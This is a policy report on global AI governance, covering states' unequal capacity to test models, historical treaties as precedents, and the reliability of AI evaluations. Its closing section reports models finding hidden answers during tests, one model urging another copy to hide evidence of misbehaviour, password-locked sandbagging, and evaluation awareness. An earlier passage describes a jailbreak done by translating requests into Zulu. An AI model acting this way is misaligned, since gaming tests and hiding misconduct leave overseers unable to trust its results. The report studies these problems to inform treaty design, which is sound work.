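A report that a model is safe should reassure a government more if the government can check it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that an imported model is dangerous, and the exporting country's institute then reports that it is safe. The government believes the institute would call 90% of safe models safe, but also 60% of dangerous ones, either to protect a national company or because it never tested in local languages. The report should then lower the government's estimate only to 31%. If the government could check the institute's work,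 and so knew that only 10% of dangerous models would pass, its estimate should fall to 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that exporters could gain too, since a government that can check has less reason to ban a safe product.

### How unequal the capacity is

The figures governments quote most often come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which took them from research by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures leave out any clusters that companies or governments have kept secret. They are a better guide to who can build a frontier model than to who can test one, because testing needs far less computing power, as the low cost of AISI's Zero Energy runs suggests.

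The Panel also cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The count predates the Global Dialogue, which is open to every UN member, so it probably overstates how many countries still take no part. But a government can attend the Dialogue without being able to test anything, and fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy.

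According to the Panel, many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most of their governments have too few technical staff to keep up with the technology. A European government without a testing institute may therefore depend on AISI's findings as much as an African one does, though Kenya does have a seat in the Network.

### Why local testing changes the evidence

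Local testers can find failures that foreign testers miss. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also not fit local habits. In East Africa, for example, a filter built around English-language bank fraud could easily miss mobile money scams that a fraudster used AI to write in a local language.

Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of harmful requests in English and 15% in a local language, and that 80% of a country's users write in the local language and the rest write in English. Its overall failure rate there is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15%, or 12.4%. A government that relied on the English result would underestimate this rate by a factor of about six.

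Some of the failures are errors of understanding, which stronger safeguards would not fix. The Panel cites research on machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The translations turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient had received intravenous insecticides. An evaluator who does not read Tigrinya could see a fluent sentence and pass it. Speech recognition also works much less well in some languages. Leading systems get less than 6% of words wrong in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*.

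Findings about AI's effects may not transfer between countries either. The Panel compares data from the United States and Denmark. In the American data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in the jobs most exposed to AI, while the Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If two rich countries differ this much, it isn't safe to use findings from either to predict AI's effects in Bangladesh.

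Local testing matters much less for some of the most extreme risks. A model that can break into a company network in Britain can break into a similar one in Fiji, so Fiji would learn little by repeating the test. However, weak safeguards in one language can endanger people who do not speak it. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that they could get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, about half the time by translating harmful requests into Zulu. The same requests in English almost never worked. Anyone with a translation program could have done this, so South African testers would have been useful to American officials too. Developers have improved their models since, and people who know languages like Zulu can check whether they have closed this gap.

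### What a minimum capacity would cost

The existing institutes are expensive. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Canada's 2024 budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, though many of them enforce the AI Act rather than test models.

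A country that only wanted to check the models its people use could spend much less. The table is a rough estimate for a small institute, and salaries would differ a lot between countries.

| Part | What it would consist of | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 engineers, security specialists and linguists, at $100,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Computing | Eight rented AI chips running all year, at $3 an hour each | $0.2 million |
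| Model access | Paid use of public services, and free downloads of models with published weights | $0.2 million |
| Local test sets | 1,000 prompts in each of three languages, and people to mark the answers | $0.1 million |
| Total | | $2 million |

The local test sets would take little work. If three speakers each spent three minutes on every answer from five models, they would need 750 hours per language, or about five months of work for one person. The hardest part would be keeping staff. An engineer who can do this work could earn several times as much at an AI company, and an institute with 15 people would struggle if three left.

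This institute could tell the Ethiopian health minister whether a model is safe to use in a clinic, but it could not easily build anything like Zero Energy. It would still need developers' consent to test a model before release or with the safeguards off.

### The remedies on offer

Free testing software is the only remedy that every state can use today. AISI released Inspect in 2024, and Singapore released Moonshot the same year. With either, a small team can run existing tests and keep proper records without writing its own software. Neither tool includes the test questions that institutes keep confidential, and a team still needs people who know how to interpret a strange result.

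The Panel also suggests regional institutes, which would let neighbouring countries share staff and test sets, and temporary postings for regulators to learn technical skills. The arrangement so far is a looser, UN-backed network for AI capacity-building, which started in Geneva in early July, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, and had 27 centres in five regions by late November, as WAM reports. These centres could train testers, but the network is for exchange and cooperation and is not itself a testing body.

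The declaration initiated by Finland and Norway, which 22 countries adopted in September, went slightly further. It called for countries in all regions to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. Kenya and South Africa were among those that endorsed it. But a government could have access to an evaluation by reading a foreign institute's report, even if it couldn't carry out the evaluation itself.

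Money is the least certain part. In July, Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, said it was "crystal clear" that states would establish the fund but named no amount, according to Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*. Later that month Guterres promised recommendations soon, according to Berker's *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (2026). In late November he still described the fund as a proposal. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. The successor will probably also have to find money for the fund.

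Foundations could pay for some of this work. According to Gulf News, a white paper that Emirates Foundation helped launch in September lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropists should fund. But any donor, whether a foundation or a government, can decide which questions get answered. Even the UN Panel depends on donors. Fudan University lists them as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

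### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement. Guterres attended the ceremony (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). WAICO now has 38 founding members, and China says the organization will focus on strengthening the global South's technology (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*).

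WAICO is still at an early stage. China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so one of the two dates may be wrong.

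WAICO's members are formally equal under its agreement, which Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of countries, describes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Each member has one vote on WAICO's council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. However, the agreement does not create a standing independent scientific body, so members could vote on a technical standard without having anyone to test whether a model meets it. The agreement also sets no limit on how much of the budget can come from one donor, which matters because WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and China is its main sponsor.

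No G7 or EU country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. WAICO is therefore unlikely to get its members better access to American models. It might get them better access to Chinese ones, but they can already download many of those.

### Does every state need its own testers?

Critics can object that 193 testing bodies are neither possible nor necessary. Even small institutes would need almost 2,900 specialists in total, and rich countries already struggle to hire them. Money is probably not the obstacle. At $2 million each, the institutes would cost $386 million a year, or about 0.05% of the $770 billion that the Panel expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. Most of the institutes would also repeat each other's work.

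Supporters reasonably reply that a state can delegate the checking to an agent it helped to choose. Small states already do this in other fields. Six Caribbean countries share an aviation authority that licenses pilots and inspects airlines, because none has enough aircraft to justify a full inspectorate. Many countries also rely on the World Health Organization's list of approved medicines, because they cannot inspect every foreign factory themselves.

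Delegating in this way gives a state more control than it has over a foreign institute. The members of a regional AI institute could appoint its director, decide which languages and risks it tests, see its raw results, and replace it if it did badly. They would still need a little expertise of their own to notice bad work. Suppose the institute published 1,000 results and 10% were wrong. A member that repeated 20 randomly chosen tests would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. If five members each repeated a different 20, they would almost certainly find one. But if the institute had falsified a single important result, one member's 20 random checks would have only a 2% chance of catching it, so members would also need to repeat some tests chosen for their importance.

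Small states may not be free to choose their testing partner. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, and in July it signed the WAICO agreement. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the alliance. If Washington carries out that threat, some governments will have to choose a partner for diplomatic reasons, even if another has better testers.

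### Does capacity-building delay agreement?

A government that wants no limits on AI can delay them by repeatedly asking for capacity-building first. Even governments that sincerely want shared institutions often take years to build them. African Union members adopted a treaty for a common medicines agency in February 2019, but it came into force only in November 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. If negotiators had to wait that long for regional AI institutes, they would miss Guterres's deadline for a framework by about five years.

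On the other side, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, counts differences in governance capacity among the obstacles to cooperation. This is plausible for any rule that every country has to enforce. If states agree to stop criminals from using a dangerous model with published weights, the criminals can move to a country whose police cannot recognise the model. Its government may sign the agreement in good faith and still be unable to enforce it.

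Whether countries need the capacity to test models before an agreement is signed therefore depends on what the agreement covers. The United States and China could limit how their companies train frontier models without waiting for Ethiopia to learn to test them. But an agreement on fraud, or on how people use AI in hospitals, would achieve little in Ethiopia until somebody could test models in its languages. States could avoid some of the delay by signing first, with an agreement that funds regional institutes and sets a date by which each region must be able to repeat a sample of tests.

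The states with the leading companies would have to accept such terms, and the United States does not seem willing to. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times. But other countries do not need American permission to train testers, write test sets and run them on any model that is already public.

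## Whether shared science has changed what states agree to

People who want a shared assessment of AI often cite the ozone layer, where scientists warned of a danger and states phased out the chemicals responsible. Sceptics can cite climate change, where states have shared an assessment since 1990 and emissions have kept rising. Agreements on European air pollution, nuclear tests and biological weapons, all of which required Cold War rivals to agree, help to explain the difference. Five cases cannot prove a general rule, but they show which parts of an agreement depended on shared evidence.

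### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so thinning it would cause more skin cancer. The warning was based on chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European producers resisted further limits.

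In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitoring but not to any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

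Scientists still disagreed about what had caused this "hole" when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Some blamed CFCs, while others suspected unusual winds or solar activity. The negotiators left the hole out of their discussions and relied on the general theory, which about 150 scientists had reviewed in an international assessment the year before. They agreed that richer countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were already taking measurements inside the hole, and two weeks after the signing their crews released results that pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs.

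So states agreed on cuts before the best evidence arrived, as people who hold the second view would hope. But they did share some science. Most governments accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone, and were mainly unsure how much damage the chemicals would do and how soon.

The protocol's rules are also easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A two-thirds vote of the parties can then lower the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Every UN member has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in about 40 years.

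Economic incentives, as well as science, contributed to this success. The US government had estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country joined in. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which penalized free-riding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, use these trade restrictions as their example of successful enforcement.

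It also helped that outsiders could check a country's compliance by measuring the air elsewhere, without needing its permission. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers then used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Air pollution in Europe

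In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from chimneys in Britain and central Europe was turning Scandinavian lakes acidic. The governments he blamed were doubtful. In the 1970s, 11 Western European countries ran a joint study through the OECD and confirmed that large amounts of sulphur were crossing borders. But they could say little about pollution from the Soviet bloc, which took no part.

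The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution included countries on both sides of the Cold War. It required no specific emission cuts but supported a joint monitoring programme, EMEP, with modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. In 1984 the parties agreed to share its costs. Stations across Europe measured sulphur in air and rain, and modellers combined these measurements with weather data to estimate how much pollution each country sent to each of the others. This worked even though the Soviet Union was reluctant to reveal the exact sources of its emissions and mainly reported what crossed its western border.

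In 1985 a group of states promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount leaving their territory, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Negotiators chose 30% because a flat cut was simple and looked fair, not because anyone had calculated that it was the right amount. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign. The states that signed had cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, but many would have made large cuts anyway. West Germany, for example, had come to support cuts in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying, and France was replacing coal with nuclear power.

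The 1994 protocol relied much more on shared science. Researchers had mapped "critical loads", the amount of acid that the soil and water in each area could absorb without lasting damage. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which American and Soviet scientists had helped to found near Vienna, built a computer model that combined these maps with EMEP's estimates and the cost of cutting each country's emissions. The model could calculate the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a given target.

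Negotiators aimed to close about 60% of the gap between the sulphur falling on each area and that area's critical load. If an area received 10 units and could absorb 4, the target was to reduce the sulphur by 3.6 units (60% of the gap of 6) to 6.4. The required cuts varied a lot because pollution from some countries did more damage or was cheaper to prevent. Britain, which had rejected the flat 30%, accepted a cut of 80% by 2010. The science narrowed the disagreement, but some governments still bargained for smaller cuts than those calculated with the model.

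This is probably the most encouraging of the five cases for the Network, because rivals paid for one set of measurements and came to use them. However, the first cuts based on a model came 15 years after the convention.

### Nuclear tests

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether states could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could detect most explosions, and could distinguish earthquakes from most underground tests above five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Formal treaty talks began that October.

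The experts' agreement did not last long. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, so the proposed system would have missed or misread many more explosions. An American calculation also suggested that a state could muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. Soviet officials suspected that Washington was using new data to reopen a question the experts had settled. Another meeting of experts in late 1959 ended in open disagreement. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

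The two governments and Britain got around the problem by leaving underground tests out of their 1963 treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments. Radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public when scientists found it in milk and children's teeth, declined sharply, but the superpowers carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. The limits of measurement clearly influenced what the treaty covered, though both countries' weapons laboratories also wanted to keep testing.

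From 1976, a group of scientists from both blocs and several neutral countries met regularly in Geneva to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data for detecting nuclear tests, and they ran trials of it for years. When states negotiated a complete test ban in 1996, they could base it on a system that experts from rival countries had already tried out together. The monitoring network now has about 300 of its planned 337 stations and laboratories, and it picked up all six of North Korea's declared tests.

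However, the 1996 treaty is still not in force. 44 named states must ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Their reasons concern their own arsenals and their relations with each other more than seismology. The treaty may still have had some effect, as only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested a nuclear weapon since states began to sign it.

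### Biological weapons

In 1969 a group of 14 experts, including an American and a Soviet scientist, advised the UN Secretary-General on the effects of chemical and biological weapons. They warned that biological weapons could spread disease far beyond their intended target. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme that year, partly because its generals doubted the weapons were useful. In 1972 states agreed to ban the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

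The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a civilian drug-making organisation called Biopreparat.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Outside researchers could not investigate there until 1992, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been downwind of the site on the same day. By then the Soviet biological weapons programme had run for about 20 years despite the ban.

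In the 1990s, experts examined 21 ways to check compliance, and negotiators spent six years on an inspection agreement. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies. Both arguments could easily come up again in a negotiation about AI.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the UN Security Council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The 1972 convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. A new ban might still be useful if it made companies build in safeguards, but if it only repeated the convention's prohibition for AI, compliance would be just as hard to check.

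### Climate

Climate change has the most thorough shared assessment of the five. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously in Hawaii since 1958. Two UN bodies created the IPCC in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and states signed a climate convention in 1992. The IPCC has since completed five more assessments, and governments approved the summaries.

Over the same period, the concentration of carbon dioxide has risen from about 350 parts per million to more than 420, and annual emissions from fossil fuels are over 60% higher than in 1990. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

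States do not always act on facts they have accepted. A government can believe everything in an IPCC report and still be tempted to free-ride on other countries' efforts. The science has still had some effect. The UN Environment Programme's projections of warming by 2100 have fallen since 2015, partly because governments that took the science seriously subsidised solar and wind power until they became cheap. Nobody can say how much higher emissions would be without the IPCC.

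### How much uncertainty is too much

The historical cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of uncertainty. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg isolated it in the laboratory. They found that groups could usually cooperate to avoid a shared loss if the players knew exactly how much effort would prevent it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much effort was needed.

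Their 2014 experiment tested how narrow that uncertainty has to be. At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20 so that nobody went home in debt. The players first announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge, then decided once how many chips to buy.

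In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computer picked it at random from a range around 150, after the players had made their decisions.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
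| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None for certain, and one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

Success disappeared between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. Suppose the players in a group are together buying just enough chips to reach the top of the range, and one player considers buying one fewer. She would save €1 and lose the €0.05 that the chip pays her, for a net gain of €0.95. If the range is 20 chips wide, leaving out the chip raises the risk of losing €15 by one in 20, which costs her €0.75 on average, so she is better off leaving it out. If the range is 10 chips wide, the risk rises by one in 10, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she is better off buying it. The gain and the average loss are equal when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

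The groups that failed gave up a lot of money. In the 140–160 version, each player would have ended up with €12 on top of the €20 if the group had bought 160 chips in equal shares, but with nothing extra if everyone had bought only the cheap chips.

For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which a class of models becomes a danger to everyone. If states face similar incentives, a report that reduces uncertainty a little may change nothing, while one that reduces it slightly more may make an agreement possible. In the experiment, the range had to be narrower than about a tenth of the threshold. AI experts are far less precise than that, since the limits on training compute in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of ten thousand.

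But the required precision also depends on how bad the loss would be. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been a range of about 158 chips, and cooperation could have made sense in every version of the game. Governments that expected a catastrophe might therefore cooperate even if they were very uncertain about when it would strike. However, they also disagree about how large the danger is.

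The experiment is a simplification. Students who play once for a few euros cannot punish a cheat, whereas states meet repeatedly and can use trade restrictions. The players also knew the odds, which states do not. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper, cites a study in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold. A warning that models could become very dangerous at some unknown point may therefore lead states to do more than they otherwise would, even if they still do not do enough.

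### What states did after each AI report

States have had shared scientific reports on advanced AI since 2024, and each has come out shortly before a large meeting.

| Evidence available | What states did next |
|---|---|
| No joint report yet | Bletchley, November 2023: 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, warned of serious harm from frontier AI and agreed to support a scientific report |
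| Interim International AI Safety Report, May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024: 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| First full report, January 2025 | Paris, February 2025: about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused |
| Second report, February 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026: the United States and China both endorsed a declaration, but its initiatives were voluntary |
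| UN Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | Geneva, July 2026: the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue summarised the discussion, without binding commitments |

There is little sign that better evidence has led to stronger commitments. States came closest to agreeing on limits for dangerous capabilities in Seoul, when scientists had finished only an interim report. Countries there hoped to propose thresholds by the Paris summit, but they agreed on no common thresholds in Paris. By then Donald Trump had returned to office and European leaders were worried about falling behind in AI, and neither change had much to do with the scientists' findings.

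The reports should be judged by more than summit declarations, because experts can also influence rules through their work inside institutions, as Haas would expect. Bengio, for example, also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of the same thinking has reached rules that companies follow. The reports may also have made governments' concerns more alike. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy discussion that July in which participants saw the agendas of different meetings converging on the same risks, partly because of the two major reports. Agreement on a list of risks is a modest achievement, but the negotiators in 1979 started with little more.

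### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that these included more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a working-level official, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The UN had released the Panel's preliminary report to give the meeting a common scientific starting point, but did so only five days beforehand, so most governments had little time to reconsider their positions.

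The main result was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They released it on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

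- Benefits and risks: AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides: unequal computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Rights: governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Cooperation: no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

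None of these settles which capabilities are too dangerous or what states should do about a model that has them. Even the convergence on rights may be weaker than it looks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the written statements from Geneva and finds that those from the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly support human rights law, while those from Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China do not mention human rights. According to the article, universal access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

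That fits what governments had asked for. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions to the organisers before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The Panel had warned about both, so states could rely on the same evidence and still disagree about which problem to tackle. Several participants in the July discussion thought the report had extended the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety and security, while others found the Geneva debate abstract.

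In his closing speech, co-chair Tammsaar said that the problem was no longer a lack of principles but "a gap of practical mechanisms", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He asked states to come to the next meeting with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* had called for the first session to end with a short list of projects, people in charge of each, a reporting cycle and a formal way to submit evidence. The Dialogue fell short of that by leaving the commitments for 2027.

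Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals, a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning just enough common practice for different countries' rules to work together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests states could achieve this with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. These steps resemble the common measurements that European states set up before they agreed on serious cuts in sulphur emissions. The steps on AI would not restrain anyone by themselves, but a state could adopt them without first accepting a particular estimate of the danger.

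The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which is more than their predecessors had to do. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but makes substantive agreement harder. Time is also short, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only this one further meeting.

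Some governments have acted without waiting for a shared scientific assessment. Leaders organised the September initiative on human control of AI partly by text message, according to Reporter.gr, which relayed interviews by *The Wall Street Journal*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. States can evidently move fast when their leaders want to. But most of the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards use AI more than they develop it, so they give up much less by supporting limits than the United States or China would.

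### How far the cases carry over

States banned biological weapons without a common way to detect them, and promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% without calculating what that would achieve. Pouget and colleagues' claim that shared scientific understanding is a "necessary precondition" for progress is therefore too strong for first agreements. Shared science became much more important when states wanted to give countries different targets, tighten a rule, or find out who was breaking it. AI negotiators could therefore start with simple duties now, but would need better evidence to agree on a precise capability threshold and defend it against a state that wanted a looser one.

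Even excellent evidence did not make states accept large costs. Cheap substitutes and trade restrictions supported the ozone agreement, but the climate agreements had neither for most of their history. Frontier AI looks more like climate in this respect. A company that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing equally profitable to sell instead, and its government may also fear losing a military advantage.

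The cases also differ in how much outsiders could measure without permission, which affects how well they carry over to AI.

| Case | What outsiders could measure | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Banned gases in the air, even from a neighbouring country | How a model behaves once anyone can use or download it |
| Air pollution | Sulphur arriving from abroad, with models to estimate its source | Attacks and fraud that involve AI, though often not whose model was responsible |
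| Nuclear tests | Large explosions at first, and much smaller ones after decades of work | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
| Biological weapons | Very little of what happened inside a laboratory | Training and testing inside a company |
| Climate | The global amount of carbon dioxide, and national emissions from energy statistics | Nothing comparable |

Biological weapons are the closest match for AI models that companies have not released. In both cases, the work takes place indoors, legitimate and dangerous research can look alike, and an inspector might learn commercial secrets. The Soviet programme is a warning against relying on promises in such conditions. That warning applies less to released models, which many people can examine, and to the largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

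Private ownership of AI has a partial precedent in CFCs. Private companies made most of the CFCs in the West, and the ozone panels benefited from industry experts who knew which substitutes worked. But AI companies also control much of the evidence about AI, so they can slow down the science as well as the policy.

The largest difference between ozone and AI is probably speed. The ozone panels could report every four years because the atmosphere changed slowly. The UN Panel reports annually, but at the rate it cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would double about two or three times between reports. States could copy the ozone protocol's rule that a two-thirds vote can tighten a limit for everyone, but they would have to be ready to vote within months of a new finding. The United States and China would also have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

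## Whether today's tests of AI systems could support an agreement

If states could outvote each other on AI, as they can under the ozone protocol, a country on the losing side would look hard for flaws in the finding behind the vote. A test result can support a treaty obligation only if it survives that scrutiny. Testers in another country should be able to get roughly the same result. The test should also distinguish models above the threshold from those below it well enough to justify what the treaty then requires, which could range from a phone call to a ban.

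The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that developers set their own thresholds without standardised tests or outside verification. The first measurement problem the Panel lists is that companies control the evidence. The other problems are technical and would remain even if testers had all the access they wanted.

### Why a test can mislead

If a model's training text includes the answers to a test, the model can score well by remembering them. Suppose a model has memorised 30 of 100 answers and can solve 40% of the other questions. It would score 58% and cross a threshold of 50%, although it can solve only 40% of questions it hasn't memorised. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, leaked questions could instead make the model look safer than it is. Testers increasingly keep their questions private, but models can now also find answers during the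 test. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests frontier models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer to a task.

Tests also become too easy. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model had reached the ceiling of three demanding benchmarks, with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest hacking tasks every time, although each would take a human expert at least eight hours. This matters less for a treaty than for research, because a test with a threshold of 60% still works when a model scores 99%. But if states wanted to add a stricter threshold for more capable models, they would need a harder test and would have to negotiate over it again.

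A model may also score lower than it could, and its developer might arrange this deliberately. A paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, which the Panel cites, showed how to train a model to hide particular abilities until a user enters a password. A model might also mislead people without being told to. METR says OpenAI reported incidents to it in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. States could punish a company for rigging a test, but a company might not know if its model had underperformed of its own accord.

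Evaluation awareness makes such deception easier. Models can recognise a test from ordinary clues, such as a company network on which nobody seems to be working. Joe Needham and colleagues, whom the Panel also cites, measured this ability in 2025 by asking models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment while METR was testing it. METR could see this because OpenAI had shared the model's raw reasoning.

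METR found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring because it was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for a treaty, because every company would want to present a clean record, and a model that hides its misbehaviour could produce one.

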